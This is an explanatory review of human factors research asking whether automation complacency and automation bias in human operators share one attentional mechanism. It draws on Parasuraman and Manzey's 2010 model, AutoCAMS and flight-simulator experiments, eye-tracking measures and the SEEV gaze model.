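# Do automation bias and automation complacency share one attentional mechanism?

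## Automation bias and complacency: definitions and the question

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, automation complacency and automation bias are two errors people can make when supervising a system that is usually right. A complacent operator watches the system too little and misses its failures or notices them late. An operator with automation bias relies on the system's output instead of examining and weighing other evidence. Aviation accident investigators wrote about complacent pilots before psychologists studied complacency in the laboratory. The term "automation bias" came from research on cockpit decision aids in the 1990s, much of it for NASA. Researchers mostly treated the two separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that they overlap and that attention plays a central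 role in both. Researchers still dispute how much of the two errors a single failure of attention can explain.

### Two errors at one console

Suppose an operator on a spacecraft uses an automated aid to monitor the life-support system. The aid has an alarm function, which reports that something is wrong, and a diagnostic function, which reports what is wrong. It has made no mistakes for weeks. Then an oxygen tank starts to leak slowly and no alarm sounds. For twenty minutes the operator could open a screen and see the pressure falling, but is busy with a log and doesn't. Later in the shift the alarm does sound, and the aid reports a faulty nitrogen valve. The operator takes that valve apart, although the readings show normal flow through it and abnormal flow through the oxygen valve.

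Missing the leak is an omission error, in which the operator fails to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. An operator who repairs the nitrogen valve makes a commission error by following an incorrect automated recommendation.

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report on her work for NASA in the 1990s, describes an experiment that counted such errors. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that prompted them when an event needed a response. These students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students without it missed 0.18, so ordinary inattention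 cannot account for the difference. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

The second figure, for commission errors, has no counterpart in the unaided group because that group received no advice. To get a baseline, an experimenter has to supply the same bad advice in another form. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study that did something close to this. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

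### What the two terms cover

Definitions of complacency vary in wording, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) lists three elements they share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some optimal or normative rate, and performs worse as a result, by missing a failure or responding slowly.

Most of the difficulty in identifying complacency is deciding how often the operator should check. If the ship's procedures require a look at the tank pressure every five minutes, an operator who has looked once in the past hour is complacent, and that complacency led to the twenty minutes of lost oxygen. An operator who kept to the rule but missed the leak because it began just after a check was unlucky rather than complacent. Without the five-minute rule, it is much less clear whether looking rarely is complacent. It may be sensible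 for an operator who has a log to finish and an aid that has been right for weeks, and Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that moving attention to manual tasks can be rational when the automation is very reliable.

Some researchers have held that complacency can be inferred only after an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, because it defines complacency partly by its assumed outcome. If an operator misses a leak and that miss is the only evidence of complacency, then complacency cannot also explain the miss. To use complacency as an explanation, researchers have to measure the operator's monitoring separately from the error and compare it with a standard fixed in advance.

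Automation bias is defined by a substitution, not by a rate of monitoring. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Under this definition, the aid's output can replace either seeking information, which at the console means opening the valve readings, or processing it, which means working out what the readings imply and comparing that with the aid's diagnosis. The definition therefore covers both an operator who never opened the readings and one who opened them but gave them no weight.

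Later writers have defined automation bias differently. *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applied the term to the resulting errors, both of omission and of commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, which emphasizes how people weigh information. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms. In "weak" automation bias, a person follows the aid, or relies on its silence, without consulting contrary evidence that was easy to reach. In the "strong" form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. They think only the weak form resembles complacency.

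They also require that contrary evidence exist and be accessible. If every reading on the console had agreed with the aid, the operator who repaired the wrong valve would have been misinformed rather than biased. They also don't count an error as automation bias when the workload was so unreasonable that it explains the lapse.

### Why omission errors appear under both headings

The missed leak fits both definitions. The operator checked the tank less often than the procedures required, which is complacency. The operator also took the alarm's silence to mean that the tank was sound instead of checking the pressure, which is automation bias.

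Studies classify omission errors differently. Skitka counts both omission and commission errors as automation bias. So does *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment in which an omission error was a prescribing mistake that the software failed to flag and the participant failed to detect. Merritt and colleagues list both errors among the possible consequences of complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) separate the two errors in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, where missing advice reveals complacency and incorrect advice triggers automation bias.

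If a researcher scores missed events as complacency and then scores the same events as part of automation bias, the two measures will correlate regardless of the attentional mechanisms involved. A fair test is to compare omission errors with commission errors and examine what the person did with the available information before each.

### Raw data, verification and two senses of attention

That information is the raw data, meaning the gauges, images or readings a person could use to judge the situation without the aid. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes raw data as the input the automation processes. At the console, the raw data are the pressures and flows, which remain available to the operator whatever the aid reports.

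Verification means checking the aid's output against the raw data before acting on it. An alarm prompts verification by bringing the operator to the console with a specific claim to check. Monitoring has no such prompt while the aid is silent, so the operator has to remember to look at the oxygen tank and interrupt another task to do it. A person could therefore be poor at monitoring but careful about verification. Verification can also be partial. If it takes three readings to tell a nitrogen fault from an oxygen fault, an operator who opens only one has not checked enough to catch the aid's mistake.

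"Attention" has two senses in this debate. Overt attention is where a person looks or which information they open. Researchers record it with an eye tracker or a click log. AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system, uses a click log because participants must open its readings one at a time with a mouse. Covert attention is the mental processing a person gives to information, and it can be absent even when they are looking at the right gauge. No instrument in these experiments records it directly, so researchers infer it, most simply by asking people afterwards what the gauge showed.

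The operator at the console could have made the wrong repair for at least three reasons. The operator may never have opened the valve readings, may have opened them without registering what they showed (looking without seeing), or may have registered that the oxygen valve looked faulty but given that fact too little weight against the aid's diagnosis (discounting). An attentional account easily explains the unopened readings, and it explains looking without seeing if covert attention counts. It has trouble explaining discounting, because in that case the operator did register the information.

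Skitka took it as clear that omission errors come from reduced vigilance. She reasoned that if commission errors come from a failure to check, both are vigilance problems at root, but if people check and then discount what they find, commission errors have a fundamentally different psychology. To test this, she gave students written scenarios with the computer's advice, the conflicting gauge readings and the stated reliability of each. The students showed no overall preference for the computer, and she concluded that commission errors come from skipped checks. The result is suggestive, but a scenario that prints both sources side by side leaves out the weeks of faultless computer performance that might lead an operator to discount a gauge.

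### Three possible answers

The dispute is about mechanism, meaning the step between the raw data and the action at which things go wrong. Three broad answers are possible.

On the one-mechanism view, reliable automation leads people to withdraw attention from the raw data, and this inattention produces both errors in different circumstances. An inattentive operator misses the leak when the aid is silent, and has nothing to check the aid's advice against when it is wrong. This is the strong reading of the 2010 proposal, although the proposal itself describes the phenomena as "overlapping."

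On the view that the mechanisms partly overlap, withdrawn attention explains omission errors and many commission errors, but some people examine the evidence properly and still follow wrong advice because they discount that evidence. The practical question is then how many people follow wrong advice for each reason.

If the mechanisms are separate, people miss events because of how they divide their visual attention among tasks, and they wrongly accept advice because of how they weigh an aid's authority against their own reading of the data. Both errors may then occur in the same workplaces, and even in the same people, though a different step fails in each.

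The answers lead to different expectations about four things that an experimenter can measure.

| | One mechanism | Partly overlapping mechanisms | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Both errors follow too little looking at the relevant readings, or looking without seeing | Omission errors follow too little looking; commission errors sometimes do | Omission errors follow too little looking; people who accept wrong advice look as much as people who reject it |
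| Verification | People who accept wrong advice skipped the check or cut it short | Many skipped it, but some checked everything and still complied | Most checked everything and still complied |
| Memory for the data | People who make either error cannot report what the readings showed | Some who accept wrong advice can report the contrary readings | Most who accept wrong advice can report the contrary readings |
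| Correlation between the errors | Strong, and a measure that reduces one error reduces the other | Moderate, and some measures reduce only one error | Weak, and measures against one error leave the other alone |

Some of these measures are more conclusive than others. Gaze data are informative mainly when they show that an operator did not look at something. An operator who never opened the oxygen valve reading cannot have discounted it, but one who opened it may have either discounted it or failed to take it in. Advocates of a single mechanism can always suppose that covert attention lapsed while the operator was looking at the reading. That is reasonable, but without independent evidence of the lapse, it makes the theory very hard to refute.

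Memory can supply some of that evidence. If the operator says afterwards that flow through the oxygen valve was abnormal, and could not have learned this later, then the operator took in the reading, and looking without seeing is no longer a good explanation. A wrong answer is less informative, because the operator may have failed to take in the reading, taken it in and forgotten it, or inferred from the aid's diagnosis what the gauge should have shown.

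Correlations are the weakest of the four as evidence about mechanism. An experiment has to keep automation failures rare, or participants stop relying on the aid, so each person has only a few chances to make either error. Scores based on so few events are noisy, and the noise can hide a real relation. Even a strong correlation may not reflect a shared mechanism, as Skitka's flight study illustrates. Among 39 students with the aid, the belief that it made their responses more accurate correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and at 0.59 with commission errors. The feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and at 0.66 with commission errors. One attentional mechanism would produce that pattern, but so would a general trust in the aid that made students look at the gauges less when it was silent and believe the gauges less when it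 was wrong.

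## The integrated model of 2010

In Skitka's flight study, general trust in the aid could have led to the two kinds of error by separate routes. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed one main route, in which whatever makes a person rely on an aid reduces their attention to the raw data, which then leads to error. Their model is a chain of steps with two feedback loops from the end of the chain back to its start. They offered it as a heuristic framework for research, without equations, so it predicts the direction of an influence's effect but not its size.

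### From complacency potential to an error

The model starts with complacency potential, a person's tendency to be inattentive when working with a particular automated system. It depends on properties of the system, such as how reliable it is and how much of the job it does, and on the person's attitudes to technology and experience of the system being right or wrong. Complacency potential is only a tendency, so an operator whose aid has been faultless for weeks may have a high potential and still check every reading.

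The task and the operator's state determine whether the potential becomes an attentional bias. An operator with nothing else to do will probably glance at the oxygen pressure now and then, however good the alarm is, but may stop when there is a log to finish. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in studies where manual tasks competed with the automated task for attention. The operator's state includes conditions such as fatigue, and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) later studied sleep loss in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*.

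An operator with an attentional bias opens fewer readings, or opens them without processing what they show. Either way, the operator loses situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing. For example, the operator no longer knows that the oxygen pressure is falling, or that flow through the nitrogen valve is normal.

Inattention leads to an error only if the automation fails. If the aid correctly reports a faulty nitrogen valve, an operator who doesn't know the valves' state still repairs the right one. If the alarm stays silent during a leak, the same operator makes an omission error, and if the aid names the wrong valve, a commission error. Errors can therefore be rare even when inattention is common. Suppose an operator skips the check on 40% of faults, and the aid misdiagnoses 1% of faults, whether or not the operator checks them. In 1,000 faults, the operator will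 accept 400 diagnoses unchecked and make about four errors.

This step also answers Merritt and colleagues' complaint of circularity. In the model, complacency exists before any failure, so researchers can measure it while the aid is working correctly.

The evidence on what determines complacency potential is uneven, and it is strongest for the automation's reliability. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment they describe, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people working manually.

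The aid's degree of automation has a less consistent effect. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 42 engineering students one of three aids in AutoCAMS. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also listed the actions needed, and the third carried them out once the student confirmed. Students with the third aid took 20.9 seconds on average to issue the correct repair order, against about 28 seconds in the other groups. They also completed fewer of the checks for the most complex faults. Yet when the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, five of the 14 students with the third aid followed it, against six and seven of 14 in the other groups. They checked less but did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often, though with groups of 14 the experiment could have missed all but a large effect. Manzey and colleagues also describe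 an earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with simulated icing, in which wrong information from an aid hurt performance more when the aid also recommended a response.

The evidence that personal attitudes contribute to complacency potential is weaker. *The effect of complacency potential on human operators monitoring* (2011) describes an experiment in which people monitored a system and then controlled it manually. Technology-related complacency affected neither their eye movements during monitoring nor their manual performance. This result counts against the personal part of the model, but the system and the person's experience with it could still determine complacency potential.

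### Two feedback loops

Each time the aid proves right or wrong, the experience changes the operator's complacency potential. These feedback loops resemble those in the trust model in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004).

The positive feedback loop amplifies itself. Correct advice raises the operator's trust, and the operator puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is usually right, the reduced effort has no bad consequences, which encourages the operator to reduce it further. This process is also called "learned carelessness". In the negative feedback loop, the operator experiences a failure, trusts the aid less, and checks it more.

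The table follows one operator through five faults. Each diagnosis takes three readings to verify.

| Fault | Aid's diagnosis | Readings opened | Result | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 3 | Right repair | Checking took time and changed nothing |
| 2 | Correct | 2 | Right repair, made sooner | Skipping one reading cost nothing |
| 3 | Correct | 1 | Right repair, sooner still | Skipping two cost nothing |
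| 4 | Wrong | 1 | Wrong repair, and the alarm stays on | The aid can fail |
| 5 | Correct | 3 | Right repair | Checking still seems worth the time |

The operator was as inattentive at fault 3 as at fault 4, and only the aid's performance differed. The negative loop also depends on the operator finding out about the failure. In AutoCAMS the warning light stays red after a wrong repair, so the operator soon discovers the mistake. If the operator never learned that the advice was wrong, they would count the episode as another success, and the failure would strengthen the positive loop.

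Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested both loops on 88 engineering students who had learned to diagnose the faults manually and had passed a test of that skill. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

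The results supported the negative loop fairly well. Nine of the 44 students without an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. This difference was statistically significant, but it depended on so few students that it would have lost significance on the same test if two of the nine had rejected the advice. In the longer sessions, students with an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92.0%.

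The early failure also affected behavior for longer than it affected trust. Reichenbach and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after one failure, but the students' checking stayed nearly complete throughout. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the loops in which trust controls checking, because the students should have started skipping some checks again as their trust returned. They may instead have remembered that the aid could fail, regardless of how much they trusted it by the end.

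The positive loop had less support. It predicts more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but among students without an early failure, three of 22 made a commission error after 20 correct diagnoses and six of 22 after five. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the prediction. Trust rose at first in the group with a long run of correct advice, but checking of the necessary readings did not decline significantly.

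The experiment with three aids gives the positive loop some support. Manzey and colleagues separated readings that were necessary for verifying a diagnosis from those that were merely useful. Over three blocks of reliable advice, students opened fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The researchers describe this as optimization, meaning that the students learned which readings they could safely ignore. The students were saving effort, as the positive loop predicts, but the readings they stopped opening would not have exposed a wrong diagnosis.

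Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that both experiments compressed a process that may take months or years at work into hours. A longer period might produce the carelessness that their experiments did not. But six students followed wrong advice after a short practice and only five correct diagnoses in the session itself, so the error does not require a long run of success.

### The case for integration

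Before 2010, researchers usually treated automation bias as a decision bias, meaning a fault in how people weigh evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey objected that some people who follow wrong advice have not looked at the evidence.

The operator missed the leak because the tank pressure was on a screen that nobody opened. If the operator also repaired the nitrogen valve without opening the flow readings, both mistakes had the same immediate cause, because the operator did not look at available information that would have prevented them. Reichenbach and colleagues similarly describe accepting automated advice without verifying it as a withdrawal of attention that resembles complacency.

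This is the strongest part of the case for integration, because it identifies the same missing step in both errors. But it applies only to commission errors in which the person skipped the check or cut it short. In the AutoCAMS experiments, a substantial share of those who accepted wrong advice had opened every reading they needed to check it. For the model to explain these errors, its defenders have to show that these people looked at the readings without taking them in.

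Parasuraman and Manzey also support their model by arguing that the same factors influence both errors. Reliable automation encourages both, and both occur in experts as well as novices. They conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. In Manzey and colleagues' study, for example, 18 of the 42 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, even though the experimenters had explicitly told them to check its diagnoses.

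This resistance is compatible with the negative loop, in which people do learn to check, because hearing that an aid can fail is different from seeing it fail. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, everyone had heard the warning, but only the students whose aid failed early had seen it give a wrong diagnosis before the final one.

### What shared influences can establish

Two errors can respond to the same influences without sharing a mechanism. For example, tired drivers miss road signs and misjudge the gap they need to overtake. Missing a sign is a failure to notice it, but a driver can misjudge a gap while staring at it. Fatigue affects both because it affects many parts of driving.

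Reliability could work the same way. A reliable alarm gives the operator less reason to look at the tank, which makes omission errors more likely. A reliable diagnosis also deserves more weight when it conflicts with a gauge, and the operator can give it that weight even while reading the gauge with full attention.

A calculation shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose two faults are equally likely, the gauges indicate the correct one 95% of the time, and the aid and the gauges make their mistakes independently. If the aid is right 99% of the time, then when the two disagree, the aid is about five times as likely to be right (0.99 × 0.05 against 0.01 × 0.95). If the aid is right only 90% of the time, the gauges are about twice as likely to be right (0.10 × 0.95 against 0.90 × 0.05). An attentive operator should side with the 99% aid, and will make a commission error when it is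 wrong. Higher reliability then increases both errors, one by changing how much the operator checks the gauges and the other by changing which source the operator believes.

The calculation does not apply to AutoCAMS, where the readings unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis. But people may favor a reliable source out of habit even when the evidence against it is decisive.

The argument from practice is weaker still. Someone who practices with a reliable aid rarely sees it fail, so they have little chance to learn to monitor it or to question its advice. Practice would then cure neither error, even if the two had nothing else in common.

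The effects of these influences can also be explained in other ways. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model of an operator as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The model reproduces the basic decline in monitoring, the effects of task complexity and varying reliability, and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. Matching the known influences therefore does not show what changes inside the person.

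Another possible common cause is an unwillingness to spend effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Someone avoiding effort might skip a reading, or might read it but not reconcile it with the aid's diagnosis. Both errors would then have the same cause, but only skipping the reading would be a failure to look.

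To support a shared mechanism, an experiment would have to show that higher reliability reduces attention to the raw data, and that this reduced attention accounts for the rise in both kinds of error. If higher reliability still increased commission errors among people who had taken in the readings equally well, some other process would be involved.

### What the model leaves out

Parasuraman and Manzey exclude from the model commission errors that come from discounting and those in which the person lacks the knowledge needed to check. For example, an operator who does not know what normal flow through a nitrogen valve looks like cannot verify the diagnosis, however carefully they read the gauge. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore claim that attention explains many, but not all, forms of automation bias.

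The design of the AutoCAMS experiments largely rules out lack of knowledge as an explanation for commission errors. The students were trained and tested, and 13 of the 14 who worked without an aid correctly diagnosed the fault that the aid misdiagnosed for the others. Workers may lack such knowledge, because they often receive a decision aid when they are inexperienced or when the raw data are hard to interpret. If many of them cannot check the aid's advice, laboratory studies will overstate the share of workplace commission errors that comes from inattention.

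The exclusion of discounting matters more for whether bias and complacency share one mechanism. It leaves out both what Jovchevski and colleagues call the strong form of automation bias and the behavior that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes in its definition of the term. The 2010 model therefore doesn't explain automation bias in that sense.

Later descriptions often make the model sound broader than it is. In 2012 Manzey and colleagues wrote that it covers complacency and "at least most kinds of automation bias", which goes further than "many" but still allows exceptions. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* cites the 2010 paper for the statement that both phenomena "result in a lack of monitoring where lack of attention plays a central role". That statement allows no exceptions, although a person who discounts a gauge may have monitored it well. *Towards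 a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) also gives the two phenomena a single origin, excessive trust. That is a different theory, because trust can affect how people weigh information as well as whether they look at it.

The claim that complacency and automation bias share one attentional mechanism is thus stronger than Parasuraman and Manzey's. They wrote that automation bias "also depends" on attentional processes similar to those in complacency, and the word "also" allows for decision bias as another factor.

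### What would count against the model

If a knowledgeable operator correctly reports the abnormal oxygen flow but repairs the nitrogen valve anyway, the case is a counterexample to the one-mechanism claim. It does not contradict the 2010 model, because that model excludes discounting.

The exclusion would make the model impossible to refute if researchers could label any inconvenient error as discounting after the fact. They have to decide in advance how to tell discounting from inattention. Reichenbach and colleagues did so by logging which readings each student opened and, as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, asking what the readings had shown. Under such a rule, the model would be seriously weakened if most commission errors came from trained people who had opened all the necessary readings and could report them accurately. Attention would then explain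 some automation bias, but it would be an exaggeration to say it explained "many" forms.

Intervention studies offer another test. If a change to the display or the task made people process the raw data more thoroughly, but they still followed wrong advice as often as before, inattention did not cause them to follow it.

A 2008 experiment more directly challenges the idea of a single complacency potential for each system. If an operator has one tendency toward an aid, a bad experience with any part of the aid should make the operator more careful with all of it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process. Some experienced the automation missing faults during training, and the rest only heard that failures might occur. Experiencing the misses reduced omission errors and complacency toward the alarm function, but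 it changed neither the number of commission errors nor complacency toward the diagnostic function.

With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on commission errors. A defender of the model could also argue, plausibly, that people form a separate complacency potential for each function of an aid, since an alarm's failure to detect faults is not evidence that the aid's diagnoses are wrong. Attention could still be the step that fails in both errors, but with this revision, the model would no longer predict that a person who has become careless about the alarm will be careless about the diagnosis.

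## Where people look when they monitor automation

Withdrawn attention can link complacency to automation bias only if it explains complacency. This should be the easier half of the argument, because an eye tracker can record whether an operator who missed a leak had looked at the oxygen screen. But people may have good reasons to look at a display less, and they may miss a failure on a display they look at often. There is fairly good evidence that automation leads people to look at the raw data less, but weaker evidence that this is why they miss failures.

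### What an eye tracker records

When people scan a console, their eyes rest on one spot, usually for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Each rest is called a fixation. Researchers divide the console into areas of interest, such as the oxygen screen and the log, and record which area each fixation falls in. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe several measures that aviation researchers derive from these records.

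Percent dwell time is the share of the task that a person spends looking at one area. Because it is a total, it does not show when the person looked. Suppose two operators each spend 10% of a twenty-minute watch on the oxygen screen. The first looks at it for six seconds in every minute, and the second studies it for the first two minutes and never goes back. If a leak starts in the fifth minute, only the first operator can see it. Neglect latency, the time between looks at an area, is 54 seconds for the first operator and 18 minutes for the second. Mumaw and Billman connect long neglect with accidents such as Turkish Airlines flight 1951, whose crew lost track of the falling airspeed during the approach.

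Researchers can also check whether a person looked at an area after something changed there. This is the most useful measure for a missed failure, because looking at the oxygen screen before the leak began could not have revealed the leak.

Scan patterns are the order in which people visit the areas. One way to summarize them is gaze transition entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one:

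H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here p(i) is the share of moves that start from area i, and p(j|i) is the probability that such a move goes to area j. An operator who always looks at the log, then the oxygen screen, then the nitrogen screen, and then the log again has an entropy of 0 bits. One who is equally likely to look next at either of the other two areas has an entropy of 1 bit. A high value could come from a thorough search or from aimless wandering.

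Fixation length is ambiguous too. Long fixations may accompany deeper processing, but Mumaw and Billman cite work suggesting that skilled pilots need only short ones because they extract information faster. None of these measures can establish that a person took in what they looked at.

### The SEEV model of gaze

SEEV, a widely used model of where people look, takes its name from salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the probability of attending to an area of interest (AOI) as

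P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the display and its surroundings, and the small letters are weights for how much each one influences the operator's attention. Salience (S) is how strongly an event, such as a flashing warning, catches the eye. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head to an area, and it is the only term that discourages looking. Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects something to happen there. Value (V) is how important the tasks served by the area are, or how serious it would be to miss something there.

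Gore and colleagues built the model into MIDAS, a NASA simulation of human operators. MIDAS calculates effort as the angle to the area divided by 90 degrees, capped at 1. It converts expectancy levels of none, low, moderate and high to 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1.

For example, the spacecraft operator might be writing in the log, with the oxygen screen 30 degrees to the side. Every weight is 1, and salience is zero because no alarm is sounding. The log takes no effort to look at, has moderate expectancy and has a value of 0.4, so it scores 1.066. The oxygen screen has an effort of 0.333 and a value of 0.6, because losing oxygen is worse than falling behind with the log. Its expectancy depends on how likely the operator thinks the screen is to show a problem that the alarm has not reported. The chance that the operator looks at the oxygen screen next is its score divided by the total for both areas.

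| Alarm's record so far | Expectancy for the oxygen screen | Score for the oxygen screen | Chance that the next look goes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often misses problems | 0.666 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Occasionally misses problems | 0.333 | 0.600 | 36% |
| Has never missed one | 0 | 0.267 | 20% |

The chance falls by more than half, although the oxygen is just as important and the operator just as diligent. The effort of looking at the oxygen screen makes the fall steeper. If the screen were right beside the log, so that looking at it took no effort, the figure in the last row would rise to 36%.

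Whether this fall counts as complacency depends on the standard used. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) distinguishes the descriptive SEEV model, which predicts where people look, from a prescriptive version for where they should look. The prescriptive version leaves out salience and effort because neither makes an area more important. Without effort in the example's sum, the oxygen screen should get 54% of the next looks when the alarm is poor and 36% when it is faultless. An operator who gives it 20% is therefore looking too little, but much of the decline from 47% is appropriate under the same standard.

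The standard is only as good as the expectancy used in it. An alarm that misses one fault in 1,000 has an 82% chance of catching 200 faults in a row. An operator who has seen it handle 200 faults will therefore probably have no experience suggesting that the expectancy should be above zero.

SEEV can also predict how often people miss failures. In *Using Modeling and Simulation to Predict Operator Performance and Automation-Induced Complacency*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2015) attempted this with a simulated robotic arm. Wickens described the experiment in a 2021 talk. Some people steered the arm by hand, some followed a guidance line, and some had an autopilot that followed the line for them. After several hours of practice with perfect automation and six more faultless trials, everyone received wrong coordinates on the seventh trial that sent the arm toward a hazard. The warning for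 nearby hazards also failed.

The model used SEEV to estimate how long people would take to look at the display where the arm's deviation was visible. A longer delay meant more collisions and near misses. How often each display changes and how much it matters depend on who is steering, so the model predicted a different failure rate for each group. The predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.97.

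That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from only three points, one for each group. Three unrelated points would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in six. People also hit or nearly hit the hazard more often than the model predicted. Wickens explained that "the eyeball is attending" while the "mindball" is not. If so, a model of where people look can rank the groups correctly and still underestimate how much people miss.

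### Gaze and missed failures

The best-known gaze evidence for complacency comes from air traffic control. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts, or aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The controllers worked in a simulation where they shared decisions with pilots. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Those who missed the conflict had fixated on the radar less with the aid than without it.

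The radar is the controllers' raw data, so Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts this pattern. The experimenters decided when controllers had the aid, so the aid probably caused the drop in looking. It is less clear that the drop caused controllers to miss the conflict. That claim would require the controllers who caught the conflict to show a smaller drop, or none.

An aid can also change where controllers look by giving them more to examine. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden had come too close together in 2011 and 2012 although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that examining the potential conflicts the tool presents may leave controllers less time to scan for conflicts themselves. A controller in this position has shifted attention away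 from part of the raw data but may be working hard and looking at the screen constantly, so "complacent" seems the wrong word.

If reliability lowers expectancy, people who watch several automated displays should look least at the most reliable one. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, had 96 people supervise three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The automation made both misses, where it failed to report something that was there, and false alarms, where it reported something that was not.

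Participants spread their gaze about equally over the three displays, even though the worst one made errors at six times the rate of the best. They also detected failures about equally well regardless of reliability, though they did worse when the workload was high. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default trust the system as a whole rather than each display separately.

This result fits poorly with the spacecraft console example, but it doesn't refute SEEV. Gore and colleagues note that people who apply the model always use the rate of events on a display to represent expectancy. If events were equally frequent on the three displays, SEEV in that form would predict equal looking however reliable the automation was. To predict less looking at a reliable display, a modeler has to count only the events that the automation leaves for the person to find, and the person has to learn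 how often those events occur on each display. With three displays to watch and other work to do, participants may not have learned this.

Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. The salience term in SEEV may explain why, since a false alarm adds something noticeable to the display and a miss leaves it unchanged. A false alarm also gives the person a definite claim to check. This difference matters when comparing omission and commission errors, because overlooking a miss is an omission error, while accepting a false alarm is close to a commission error.

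The same difference appears when the automation hardly ever fails. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only one miss and one false alarm. 34% of participants (about 25 people) identified the miss, while 67% (about 49) identified the false alarm. We can't tell from these totals whether the same people caught both, because the overlap could be anywhere from one person to 25.

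People who detected the failures looked longer at the central feed and moved their eyes to it more often. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes centered on it. These results appear to support an attentional account.

### Why less looking may not cause the miss

Half of the two-minute window comes after the false alarm, which makes this kind of finding hard to interpret. A person who notices something odd will look around to find out why, so noticing may have produced the complex scan. Comparing only the looks made before the failure would remove this problem, but those looks could not have revealed a failure that had not yet happened.

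People who look more may also be more alert, know the task better or care more about doing it well, and any of these could help them notice a failure once they look at it. A sleepy operator who glances at the oxygen screen twice an hour might miss a leak even while looking straight at the screen. Sleepiness would then cause both the infrequent looking and the poor detection, and making the operator look more often would help less than the correlation suggests.

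Wickens and his colleagues pooled a wider set of experiments that varied how much of the work the automation did. With more automation, people were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. But the loss of awareness was small, and Wickens also cautions that a correlation between awareness and performance does not show that one causes the other.

To settle the matter, an experiment would have to change where people look and nothing else about the task. An air traffic experiment that Wickens describes partly does this. Forty-eight people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts, and half of them also had a display showing the aircraft's altitudes from the side. The first time the aid gave a recommendation that would have sent an aircraft into other traffic, the people with the extra display coped much better. However,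 the display gave them raw data that the others did not have in that form, so it could have helped them even if they looked no more carefully.

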